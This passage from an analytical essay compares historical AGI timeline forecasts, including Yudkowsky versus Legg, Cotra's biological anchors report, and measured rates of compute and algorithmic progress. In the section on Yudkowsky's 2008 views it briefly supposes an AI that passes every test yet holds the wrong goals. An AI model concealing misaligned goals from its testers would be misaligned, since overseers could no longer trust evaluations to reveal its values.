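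Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a question on which their forecasts differed: whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by about four to one, though it is a single case and both of them had thought it unlikely. It supports his expectation that abilities can arrive sooner than a smooth trend suggests. It doesn't support the basement scenario, because two of the largest AI companies built those systems.

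His claim about Hanson is partly justified. Hanson expected content to come from projects like Cyc, but general learning methods have worked much better than facts entered by hand. Hanson's side of the debate has held up better, though, on whether a small team with little computing power would build AGI first.

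## Whether computing power or understanding sets the date

By 2021 Yudkowsky had a more precise argument against dating AGI from hardware than the one he had used against Hanson. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he writes that the date depends on three quantities:

1. How much computing power is available over time. Anyone can graph this, and it has grown steadily.
2. How quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure.
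3. How much computing power AGI needs at each level of that knowledge. About this, he says, "we know almost nothing".

A forecaster needs all three, so not knowing any one of them makes the date unreliable. Yudkowsky compared people who concentrate on the hardware graph to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He did think it safe to predict that AGI would arrive eventually. The computing power it requires falls as people learn more, and the available power rises, so at some point there will be enough, but nobody could plot how the requirement would fall.

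### What an error costs in years

Suppose the largest computer runs at $10^{15}$ FLOPS, speed doubles every eighteen months, and a forecaster believes that AGI, given what people know today, needs $10^{18}$ FLOPS. The gap is a thousandfold, or ten doublings, so she predicts AGI in fifteen years. Even if she is exactly right about hardware growth, a thousandfold error in her estimate of the computing power needed would move the date by fifteen years. If AGI needs a thousand times more than she thought, the wait is thirty years, and if it needs a thousand times less, somebody could build it now.

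New knowledge shortens the wait. If the largest machine runs at $C$, AGI currently needs $N$, machines double in speed every $d$ years and discoveries halve the requirement every $h$ years, then AGI becomes possible after

$$t = \frac{\log_2(N/C)}{1/d + 1/h}$$

years. With $h = 2$, the forecaster's fifteen years shrink to eight and a half, and with $h = 1$ they shrink to six. The formula assumes a steady stream of discoveries. One discovery that cut the requirement a thousandfold would make AGI possible at once.

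Whether fifteen years is a serious error depends on how much the forecaster claimed. The fictional Moravec in Yudkowsky's essay replies that three orders of magnitude are "just 10 years of Moore's Law", and that a date between 2000 and 2020 would still be a bold prediction. Legg claimed more than that, with a 90% region from 2018 to 2036. At one doubling every eighteen months, computing power would double twelve times in that period, growing by a factor of about 4,000. Estimates of the brain's computing power alone differed by a factor of ten thousand, and nobody knew how efficient the first AGI would be compared with a brain. Legg didn't get his range from this calculation, since he also allowed time for finding algorithms, but hardware could not have justified so narrow a range.

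Yudkowsky denied that biology could be used to estimate how much computation AGI would need. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and he expected them to use computation just as differently. This argument goes a bit too far, because the energy a calculation takes depends on the machine, while the number of operations depends mostly on the method. A count of the brain's operations is therefore informative about any machine that uses a similar method, but neither Moravec nor Legg could show that the first AGI would use one.

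He was confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs, partly because the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows at its temperature. He thought the brain's figure was more than builders with perfect understanding would need, but might be much less than the first to succeed will need.

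### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's confidence in 2009, defended compute-based forecasting in the top-voted comment under Yudkowsky's essay. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the comment in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute. Shulman thought of AI progress in terms of a production function, the equation economists use to relate an industry's output to its inputs. His inputs were compute, human research and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thought compute should have "pride of place" in a forecast.

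A simple equation for Shulman's comment, which contains none, is $Y = C^{\alpha}L^{\beta}$, where $Y$ is output, $C$ is compute, $L$ is labour, and the exponents measure how much each input contributes. According to Shulman and Sandberg's figures, hardware grew a billionfold from 1970 to 2010 and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, which are increases of 9 and 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the exponents are equal, compute accounts for 87% of the growth in output on this scale. For labour to account for half, $\beta$ would have to be about seven times $\alpha$.

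This calculation can't show what the exponents are. Shulman acknowledged that if compute and labour had always grown in step, nobody could tell which mattered more, and he pointed to experiments that separate them. Paul Christiano described one such experiment that he had commissioned on chess. With a modern program, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With the old program and modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute. But Christiano added that software looks much more important if the aim is to match the play of 2015, because the old programs basically can't reach that level on any amount of hardware.

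Forecasting AGI is more like the second case, since nobody had reached the standard with old methods. Vanessa Kosoy made much the same objection to Shulman, asking whether any scaled-up version of Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm benefits from more compute only within a certain range. New algorithms are only somewhat better than old ones within the old range, and their main advantage is that they keep improving beyond it. Xu credited most of that later improvement to hardware, but it is just as reasonable to credit the algorithm, because the extra hardware would have achieved little without it.

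Shulman's better answer was that compute also helps produce the knowledge, as Legg had argued in 2009. If discoveries tend to follow the compute needed to make them, a forecaster can learn something about Yudkowsky's second quantity from the graph of the first. Kosoy took this to mean that researchers find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute fairly soon after that compute becomes available. She found it suspicious that performance would then rise smoothly with compute across very different algorithms.

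None of this measures the third quantity. Shulman suggested using biology to set limits on it, since AGI probably needs more computation than an insect's brain performs and less than evolution used. A character in Yudkowsky's essay says that $10^7$ operations per second are probably too few for AGI and that $10^{19}$ are probably enough. If hardware speed doubles every eighteen months, it takes sixty years to cross that range.

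### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed attempt to estimate the requirement in a 169-page report in 2020. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably have to be about as intelligent as a person. Unlike Moravec and Legg, she estimated the compute needed to train the AI as well as to run it. Alexander describes her main calculation as follows:

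1. The brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOPS, within a plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient, which gives $10^{16}$, the figure Legg had used.
2. A neural network that does ten operations per second for each parameter (each adjustable number in it) would then have about $10^{15}$ parameters. GPT-3 had about $10^{11}$.
3. Training such a network takes $10^{30}$ FLOP or more, depending on its "horizon", which is how long the AI must act before it finds out how well it did. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplies the total by a thousand.

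Cotra added three other biological anchors. The first is the computation a human brain does while growing up, roughly $10^{15}$ FLOPS for $10^9$ seconds. The second is all the computation animals' nervous systems did during evolution. Nervous systems have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds, and she assumed $10^{20}$ animals alive at any moment, each with the $10^5$ FLOPS of a nematode worm. For the third, she treated the human genome as the list of parameters to train.

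| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

At 2020 prices, $10^{33}$ FLOP would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars, so Cotra had to forecast how quickly this would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

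Yudkowsky's essay was mainly an attack on this report. Cotra estimated that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, if so, a language model built only from techniques known before 2017 should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only about twice the compute. He thought this was plainly wrong, because people who invent a new kind of AI do more than make the old method more efficient. Later experiments, described below, support him on this point.

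### What went wrong with 2052

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him. He relied on John Crox's check of its inputs against data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The check compares growth in "effective compute", which is the compute in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, imply annual growth of 3.6-fold. Epoch's data gave 10.7-fold, from a 3.6-fold annual increase in compute and a threefold increase in efficiency.

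Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. Her largest error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She had started from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

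The annual growth factor of 10.7 is about three times the 3.6 implied by Cotra's assumptions, so after six years the world had some 700 times more effective compute than it would have had under those assumptions. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough calculation from Cotra's middle anchor of $10^{33}$ FLOP gives the same year. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train in 2020, ten orders of magnitude less than the anchor. Effective compute grows that much in a little under ten years at 10.7-fold annual growth, compared with eighteen years at 3.6-fold.

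Alexander concluded that the method had worked well apart from one bad input, and that Cotra had been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. He thought Yudkowsky's criticism of the method had proved less accurate, since no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. But he credited Yudkowsky with expecting AGI sooner than the report did. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something else before the 2050s.

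This is too generous to the method. The figure that failed measured the growth of knowledge, Yudkowsky's second quantity, which he had said was hard to graph. Nobody has checked his third quantity. The new date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but AGI hasn't arrived to confirm it, and the corrected model and the forecasters may be wrong in the same way. The reassessment does show that Cotra's date was very sensitive to one growth rate, and that people could measure this rate reasonably well five years later.

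In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph found a problem in Cotra's treatment of the third quantity. She had judged how efficient AI would be relative to the brain by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The requirement is supposed to depend on what people know about AI, which barely affects these comparisons.

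*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to averaging the anchors. If an estimate multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. This works only if every guess is roughly right, and averaging several bad anchors doesn't produce a good one. Alexander had answered a similar criticism by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. That removes the worry about nematodes, but the forecast then depends on a single anchor, whose horizon is itself a guess.

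The reply also argues that the paradigm did change. Since 2024 developers have improved results by having models generate a long chain of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. Training GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much compute as training GPT-4, whereas earlier steps between GPT models were about a hundredfold. Much of the recent progress therefore came from a source that Cotra had not modelled. One commenter answered that this kind of compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it doesn't alter the long-run trend much. Alexander had considered the change too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky meant. Both readings are defensible, because Yudkowsky never said how large a change would have to be to count.

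### How fast compute and efficiency have grown

Compute has been measured better than understanding. Besides Epoch's estimate of 3.6-fold growth a year, Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that training compute for notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Legg's graph of supercomputers implied a little under twofold. The difference is mostly due to AI companies spending more money, since they have bought more chips each year as well as better ones, and have run them for longer on each model.

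Efficiency is much less certain. The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had fallen about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also found about threefold in 2025. Ho and colleagues got a higher figure that year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which covers more kinds of ability. In effect, they assume that a model's capability is

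$$k \ln C + b,$$

where $C$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b / k}$ times less compute. For the LLaMA family of models, $k$ is 0.18 and $\Delta b$ is 0.30, which gives a factor of about five. The uncertainty in $\Delta b$ alone stretches this from two to ten. A low $k$ raises the estimate, because improvements that compute doesn't explain must then have come from somewhere else.

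The highest estimate comes from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI researcher finds, for each level of capability, the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through these over time. The median slope across levels from 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, preferred the median because dropping two data points lowers the weighted average from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year, or from about 58-fold to 44-fold. Overall, MIRI expects 20-fold progress in the following year.

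MIRI was measuring "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly others can match, with little compute, what a leading developer has already done. This is easier than doing it first. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's ability for about 3% of the training compute. Nobody can distil the first AGI from an earlier one, so the compute needed to build it is probably falling more slowly than MIRI's rate.

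Epoch AI's 2026 overview *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these estimates and adds a best guess of tenfold a year, which includes improvements made after the main stage of training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× |
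| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The first two ranges are 95% intervals, the last two are 80% intervals, and the range for the *Rosetta Stone* paper spans the 95% intervals of several model families. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because most of the estimates rest on a few dozen models whose compute outsiders have to guess, and the statistical ones often assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues found. Estimates that agree don't always support each other, either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, all implying a halving every six to eight months, describe different things, and that one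 of them describes the cost of running a model rather than training it.

These rates also include gains that don't come from better algorithms. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, though the two designs look fairly similar. Epoch thinks better data explains part of this, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the change from GPT-2's design to that of the recent open model OLMo-2 with the change from a 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Their result suggests that most of the gain came from the data, though they call this a naive interpretation. If that interpretation is right, much of what forecasters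 count as growing knowledge of intelligence is closer to what Hanson called content, and companies can buy a good deal of it.

### Efficiency that depends on scale

The formula with $k$ and $b$ assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The *Rosetta Stone* paper acknowledges that its data are too limited to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and their findings matter a great deal to the dispute between compute and insight.

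They first took a small modern language model and swapped out its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once, while its predecessor, the LSTM, reads them in order. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, made training about eight times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives about 22 times. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

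Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, and the gap widened as the models grew. Suppose errors fall with compute $C$ in proportion to $C^{-a}$ for the old method and $C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $b$ is larger than $a$. To match the new method at compute $C$, the old one needs compute proportional to $C^{b/a}$, so the new method's advantage grows as $C^{b/a - 1}$. If $b$ is 20% larger than $a$, each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage by a factor of about 1.6.

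By extrapolation, the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at the compute typical of 2017. This supports Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's rate, because a developer limited to the LSTM would have needed far more than twice the compute. At the compute of 2023, switching to an early transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of data, which researchers worked out in 2022, multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it comes from the transformer and the better balance, whose benefits depend on scale.

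The experiments were small, with the largest transformer having 29 million parameters. The 2023 figures extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, so a slight error in the exponents would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which may make the LSTM look worse than it is. The total still falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, reviewed earlier advances and found that the most important ones tended to depend on compute. When the team tried these advances on a small model, the model did not improve or got slightly worse. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team adds that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop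 and validate.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of compute-based forecasts can claim most of the measured growth. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute in language models rose by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly a decade, while efficiency rose by a little more than four. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the rise in efficiency also happened because training runs got bigger. That would strengthen Legg's point about using computing power to search for algorithms, since a researcher with a small computer might try the best idea of the decade and see little improvement. It would also make Yudkowsky's basement team less plausible. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, a very small training run by modern standards, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in ten years, while hardware improved about 32 times under Moore's law.

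The same experiments support the insight-driven view. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale, so efficiency depended much more on one rare discovery than on a steady accumulation of small ones. Nobody could have predicted the date of that discovery from a graph of supercomputer performance. Past rates of progress may also be of little use for predicting future ones. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all share one further improvement to the transformer. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays constant when measured against ordinary transformers, because the improvement saves half the compute at every size. A forecaster could therefore report rapid progress in algorithms for years after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

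There is no good way to divide the gain between compute and the transformer, because each was worth far less without the other. For forecasting, compute has the practical advantage that people can measure it in advance. Its rapid growth also means that errors in the third quantity shift the forecast date less. A thousandfold error shifts the date by fifteen years if compute doubles every eighteen months, but only about five if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than three if effective compute grows 10.7-fold. At that last rate, effective compute would grow by the seventeen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors in less than seventeen years. The trends Legg and Moravec used were too slow to offset errors this way, and today's forecasters will have the benefit of faster growth only while companies can keep spending several times more on each generation of models.

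## Whether training in machine learning explains the difference

Legg had a doctorate in machine learning and Yudkowsky was self-taught, so their forecasts may have differed because Legg knew the subject better. This explanation holds only if Legg learned from his training which methods would succeed, and based his dates on that judgement. His technical bets from 2009 to 2011 give some support to the first claim and very little to the second.

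### What became of Legg's technical bets

Legg did best on the general questions. He expected people to create AGI mainly by training it instead of programming its knowledge and skills by hand, and developers have built nearly all the leading systems since then this way. He also expected graphics cards to matter. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics cards. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The training took five or six days. It would have taken about a year and a half on processors a hundred times slower, the difference Legg had reported for deep belief networks.

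Legg's view of reinforcement learning has held up fairly well. In 2013 DeepMind demonstrated a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It used Q-learning, one of the three methods Legg thought the brain might use. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which also improved through reinforcement learning, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But the most general systems so far, language models, get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word in a text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to refine what the model has learned, making its answers more useful and its reasoning more reliable. Legg had instead pictured reinforcement learning as the system underlying everything else.

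The methods he named as substitutes for the cortex did worse. Deep belief networks and echo-state networks were both ways around the same difficulty. Gradient descent has to carry the error back from the output through every layer, and at each layer it multiplies the signal by the slope of the units' response. For the S-shaped response that was common at the time, this slope is never more than a quarter. After ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most

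$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-6}$$

of its original size, so the first layers barely learn. Training the layers one at a time, as in a deep belief network, avoided this, and so did training only the last layer, as in an echo-state network.

By about 2012 researchers had simpler remedies, including units whose slope is one whenever they are active, better starting values for the connections, and far more labelled data. They could train all the layers together, and the layer-by-layer method fell out of use. Networks that process sequences had a similar problem across time steps, and once researchers could train all their connections, there was little reason to leave most of them random. Echo-state and liquid computation are still used in specialised work, such as predicting chaotic systems, but neither they nor slow feature analysis became a standard part of large systems.

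Legg's description of what these methods were for was much more accurate than his list of candidates. He wanted a layered model that could learn the structure of data unfolding over time and generate new examples, and he expected one within ten years. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, fits that description and met his deadline. It is harder to say whether such a model does what a cortex does, since he also expected it to handle perception and movement. Although he got the particular methods wrong, predicting the right type of model is a respectable result for a ten-year forecast of research.

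He could also tell whose work mattered. When a reader asked in the comments under his December 2009 post what to read to catch up, Legg recommended papers by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on deep belief networks and the reinforcement-learning textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. All four have since won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. His training surely helped him choose well, but knowing which work matters isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive.

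### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008

Yudkowsky understood how neural networks worked. In November 2008, on the blog where he debated with Hanson, he explained why the first ones, the perceptrons of 1957, were so limited. A perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds a constant $b$, and answers yes if the total is above zero. It can't learn to answer yes when exactly one of its inputs is on, because the weights would have to satisfy

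$$b \le 0, \quad w_1 + b > 0, \quad w_2 + b > 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, while adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$.

A middle layer of units with a nonlinear response solves the problem, but researchers then need to calculate how much each weight inside the network contributes to the error. Backpropagation does this. By Yudkowsky's count, researchers took seventeen years to find it, although in hindsight it looked so simple that he would have guessed a few hours or days. He took this as a warning not to postpone work on Friendly AI, whose theory might take just as long.

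He thought backpropagation worked well on a wide class of real problems, but he objected to how people promoted it. They presented neural networks as a revolution against logical AI, although the networks had themselves failed to produce real AI for thirty years. He added that this failure alone proved nothing. In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, a post from the same month, he criticised people who recommended neural networks by linking them with things people already liked, such as by praising them as decentralised.

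He attacked the comparison between neural networks and the brain in *Failure by Analogy*. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, sharing only "the spiderwebby look". He suggested that brains might work well because natural selection had spent so long improving their design, and that they might consist of neurons only because evolution couldn't invent transistors. He asked why people compared the networks with a human brain and not with an earthworm's. He also made fun of someone who counts the signals between the brain's neurons, raises venture capital for a supercomputer of the same speed, and expects intelligence to emerge from it. This caricatures Moravec's method, since neither Moravec nor Legg thought hardware alone would be enough.

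Comparing neural networks to an earthworm's brain would have been reasonable in 2008, when the networks were tiny. But a human brain has millions of times as many neurons as an earthworm's, so the comparison also suggests trying a much bigger network. Evolution changed the design as well as the size, so this is only a suggestion. Yudkowsky was right that resemblance to the brain couldn't prove a network would become intelligent, but a researcher deciding what to try next doesn't need proof. One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that analogies are "great guess generators", and Legg had used the brain this way when he called its reinforcement learning a good hint.

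Yudkowsky's other objection was that nobody could see how a trained network reached its answers. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008) he recalled a man who asked whether he was using neural networks to build AI. "I think emphatically not," he replied. When the man said the networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how, Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works is bad.

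Yudkowsky had explained why it was bad a couple of days earlier. Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, suggested that developers who took the danger seriously could isolate their AIs, test their values, and slow down enough to keep track of them. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might modify itself a billion times in a row and would have to keep exactly the right goals throughout. He thought tests couldn't guarantee this, because the AI would later face different conditions. He thought only new mathematics could, and it is hard to prove anything like this about a network whose workings nobody understands.

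The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had challenged a similar argument in an earlier email exchange, *Two draft papers*, where he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had found a problem with training in general. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's examples were primitive systems that failed trivially, such as one that couldn't tell a human from a smiley. Better networks have since learned to make that distinction, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was worried about networks that do well on every available test and still have the wrong goals.

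As well as his doubts about safety, Yudkowsky claimed in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that real progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. When LessWrong readers discussed the post again in December 2012, a few months after the ImageNet result, one of them pointed out that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed other methods. This was the better prediction, because developers need to understand the training procedure, which is quite simple, but not the far more complicated algorithm it finds. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Yudkowsky published around the same time, still described early hopes for intelligent neural networks as "wishful thinking", according to a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen.

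Yudkowsky conceded part of this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he hadn't expected people to get all the way to AGI by adding more layers to transformers, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought this approach could. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. He had expected at least one more discovery on the scale of the transformer before a system came this close to general intelligence. He did not withdraw his objection about safety, and researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside neural networks.

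### Gwern's assessment

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has given the best-known account of who foresaw the success of deep learning. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3, he argued that simple networks might become generally intelligent if trained on enough varied data with enough compute. In a 2023 comment, he wrote that "everyone except Shane Legg was wrong" about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg was wrong about important things.

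According to Gwern, half of Legg's confidence came from hardware projections like those of Moravec and Kurzweil. The other half came from his enthusiasm for the neuroscience of the mid-2000s, which seemed to be finally explaining how the brain works. Under this plan, DeepMind only had to wait for enough compute and then combine its brain-inspired modules into a single agent. Gwern gives the example of Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020 that beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. But he thinks researchers have forgotten or abandoned most of that neuroscience work, and that the transformer draws even less on neuroscience than most designs do. When he wrote this, DeepMind was behind in language models.

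Gwern is right that neuroscience contributed much less than Legg hoped, but "half" exaggerates how much of the forecast depended on it. Legg expected very little help from research on the cortex for at least five years, so he turned to machine learning for that part. Neuroscience mattered more to his case for reinforcement learning, where it gave him a reason to trust a method that AI researchers already had. Sutton and Barto developed temporal difference learning in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' experiments with animals, and neuroscientists recognised it in dopamine cells in the 1990s.

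Legg's more serious mistake in his 2009 post was to pay too little attention to the computation needed for training. He compared the speed of computers with the speed of a brain, and concluded that computer power was unlikely to be an obstacle for much longer. Gwern reports that OpenAI used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, to train GPT-3. A computer as fast as Legg's estimate of the brain would have needed a year for this, and GPT-3 was well short of AGI. Gwern criticises Moravec for the same mistake.

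Legg also expected AGI designers to copy various features of the brain's learning system. Gwern's essay describes many abilities that people thought would need special designs but that appeared once a simple network was large enough and had enough varied training. For example, the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues were surprised to find that their programs learned how to learn. Botvinick said this would happen to any system whose memory is shaped by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks: "You can't stop it." If more of the brain's features emerge from training in this way, designers will need neuroscience even less than Legg thought.

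"Everyone except Shane Legg" is also too strong. Gwern writes in his 2020 essay that Moravec's decades-old dates were holding up, and Yudkowsky has credited Hassabis with predicting that deep learning would work at all. Gwern probably means the people who wrote about the future of AI on LessWrong, since he says he got the timing wrong himself.

Gwern also defends Yudkowsky, who he says never denied that neural networks could work. Gwern says Yudkowsky mainly objected that they were black boxes, which would be extremely difficult to make safe enough for a system with power over humanity. Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, but so was nearly every other LessWrong reader who had looked at the subject, because the networks of 2008 were so unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tirelessly promoted his laboratory's work, could show nothing better than success in a handwritten-digit recognition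 contest.

Another commenter thought there had been more to see, and described a lecture Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton's network compressed images of handwritten characters through a narrow middle layer and learned to reconstruct them. This required no labels, so he could train it on as many images as he liked. A small ordinary network could then learn to name the characters from the middle layer. Language models also get most of their ability from unlabelled data, so the lecture did contain a clue. But recognising digits is very far from AGI, and the clue would have been easy to miss.

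Gwern's defence holds for what Yudkowsky thought possible. In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which people have powerful, mature AI techniques that combine to produce an unfriendly AI but are useless for building a friendly one. He had just named neural networks as an example of an unsuitable technique, so he must have thought they might contribute to AGI. The defence is weaker on what he expected, because he would hardly have written that progress requires understanding if he had thought neural networks would probably succeed.

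One of Yudkowsky's defenders has suggested that he would have kept quiet if he had foreseen modern networks, to avoid encouraging people to build something unsafe. A critic replied that he could still have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, a string of characters that hides the text but lets anyone check it later. He is not known to have done so, and there is no reason to credit him with a forecast that nobody can check.

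### Researchers with the same training

In December 2008 Yudkowsky complained that people dismissed his views because he had no PhD. Hanson answered that a doctorate, and the opinions of people who had one, could certainly be relevant. If a doctorate in machine learning tended to lead people to dates like Legg's, other researchers in the field should have reached similar ones, but few did. Josh Tenenbaum, whom Shulman named as a counterexample in 2009, was not unusual. Hinton, who had introduced deep belief networks and knew more about them than Legg did, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that until recently he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further.

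Hanson had done machine-learning research at NASA before he became an economist. Yet the day after his post on friendly projects, he wrote that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". Yudkowsky asked whether a baby doesn't get raw data. Hanson replied that babies also inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that an AI would have to acquire large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky expected an AI to start with much less built in and to learn the rest. Language models support both views to some extent, because they start with very little built in and then learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, was closer than Hanson on whether a general learning method could work.

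Surveys show the same pattern on a larger scale. Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, using questions adapted from a survey of climate experts (Baum 2010, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*). Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about when. In a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The table compares the median answers with Legg's answers from his 2011 interview.

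| Group | Replies | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
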